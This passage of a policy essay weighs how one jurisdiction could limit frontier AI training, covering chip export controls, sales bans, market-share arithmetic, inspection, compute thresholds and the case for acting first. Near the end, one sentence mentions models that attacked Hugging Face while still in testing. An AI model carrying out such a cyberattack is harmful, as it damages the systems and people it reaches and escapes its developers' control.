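Some countries control a scarce input instead. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Either government could restrict exports to slow AI development everywhere, including in countries that ignore its other laws. But restrictions would take time to work, because developers would keep the chips they already had. They would also be hard to target at dangerous models, since the same chips can train harmless ones. Threatening restrictions might be more useful than imposing them, because imposing them would give buyers a strong reason to develop another source.

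### If one jurisdiction limited training

No frontier AI law now in force in the United States limits the capability of the models a company can train. Suppose California banned training models above a certain level of capability without approval from an independent body.

If the ban covered only training inside California, a developer could rent computers in Texas and leave its researchers in San Francisco. If it covered every company based in the state, some might move their headquarters. California could instead ban in-state sales of any model that broke the limit, as Proposition 12 does with pork.

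Even that might not stop the training. A company could sell its older models in California and the stronger model everywhere else. To change the company's decision to train it, California would have to ban all products from any company that broke the limit anywhere. *Ross* upheld a ban on one kind of product, so this much broader ban would be harder to defend in court.

Suppose a company would earn *W* a year worldwide from models within the limit, or *S* from stronger ones, and the jurisdiction accounts for a share *s* of its sales. If it breaks the limit and loses that market, it earns (1 − *s*) × *S*. It therefore makes more by obeying when:

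*s* > 1 − *W*/*S*

If, to use invented figures, *W* is $8 billion and *S* is $10 billion, the jurisdiction needs more than 20 per cent of the company's sales, so a state with 12 per cent would fail and a bloc with 25 per cent would succeed. But if rivals ignore the limit and release stronger models, customers will leave the company that obeyed. If that cuts *W* to $5 billion, the jurisdiction needs more than half of the company's sales, and the bloc fails too. A market large enough to enforce a limit that everyone follows may therefore be too small to enforce one that rivals ignore.

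Rivals outside a limit also restrict how much delay it can cause. If the closest rival is nine months behind the leaders, after about nine months someone will have trained the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent, even if the limit lasts for years. The delay could be longer if that rival depends on copying the leaders. The limit could do more harm than good if the rival takes fewer precautions.

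A state limit would also give the industry a strong reason to ask Congress to cap how strict state laws can be, and the current administration already opposes much milder state laws. A federal limit would avoid this problem and bind every developer in the country, including those that left California. Foreign governments could not override it, though they might welcome the companies it drove away.

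The limit would need inspectors as well. A release is public, but from outside a data centre a training run can look much like any other large computing job. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, but the Commission still relies largely on what they disclose. In most countries the checks are weaker. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 90 of which allowed a company or agency to assess itself. A host government could send inspectors to data centres at home, but rivals abroad and their governments would want proof of compliance before accepting a similar limit.

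A limit based on computing power is easier to check than one based on capability, because computers keep records of their use. But a computing limit can miss dangerous models. CSIS warns that more efficient training could give small models the abilities of today's largest models, so fixed thresholds would need updating.

A rule that limited only the release of models would be simpler to enforce but would protect people less. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a ban on release would not have stopped them. A jurisdiction also cannot protect itself from a cyberattack by keeping a model off its own market if attackers can use the model elsewhere.

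### Should one jurisdiction act first?

The case for acting alone is strongest when the jurisdiction hosts most of the developers. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so one government can regulate much of the industry without waiting for a treaty. Its officials would learn how to inspect training and judge safety tests, and could show other countries what works. They would also have a tested law to offer after a serious accident, when many governments might want one. Precedents in shipping and bribery suggest that a country can persuade others to accept a rule by first imposing it on its own companies. If no international agreement is likely, waiting for one also leaves the danger unregulated.

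The main argument against acting alone is that developers could leave, and the jurisdiction would lose the source of its influence. It could no longer inspect them, and the government of the place they move to may regulate them less. American exporters stayed in business during the twenty years it took for the US ban on foreign bribery to become an international convention, but a strict training limit could make a company lose its lead within months. A failed attempt might also persuade other governments that no limit can work, much as the EU's difficulties with the AI Act have given them reasons not to copy it.

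The case for going first is much stronger for publication duties, incident reports and audits than for a strict limit on training. These duties cost large developers little, so few would move to avoid them, and they remain useful to the first jurisdiction even if nobody follows. Most of the benefit of a training limit depends on rivals stopping too. A jurisdiction could write a limit that takes effect only when other major hosts adopt the same rule, as Connecticut and Maine did with their food-labelling laws. That would remove the risk of acting alone, but the two states' rules never took effect because too few others joined them.
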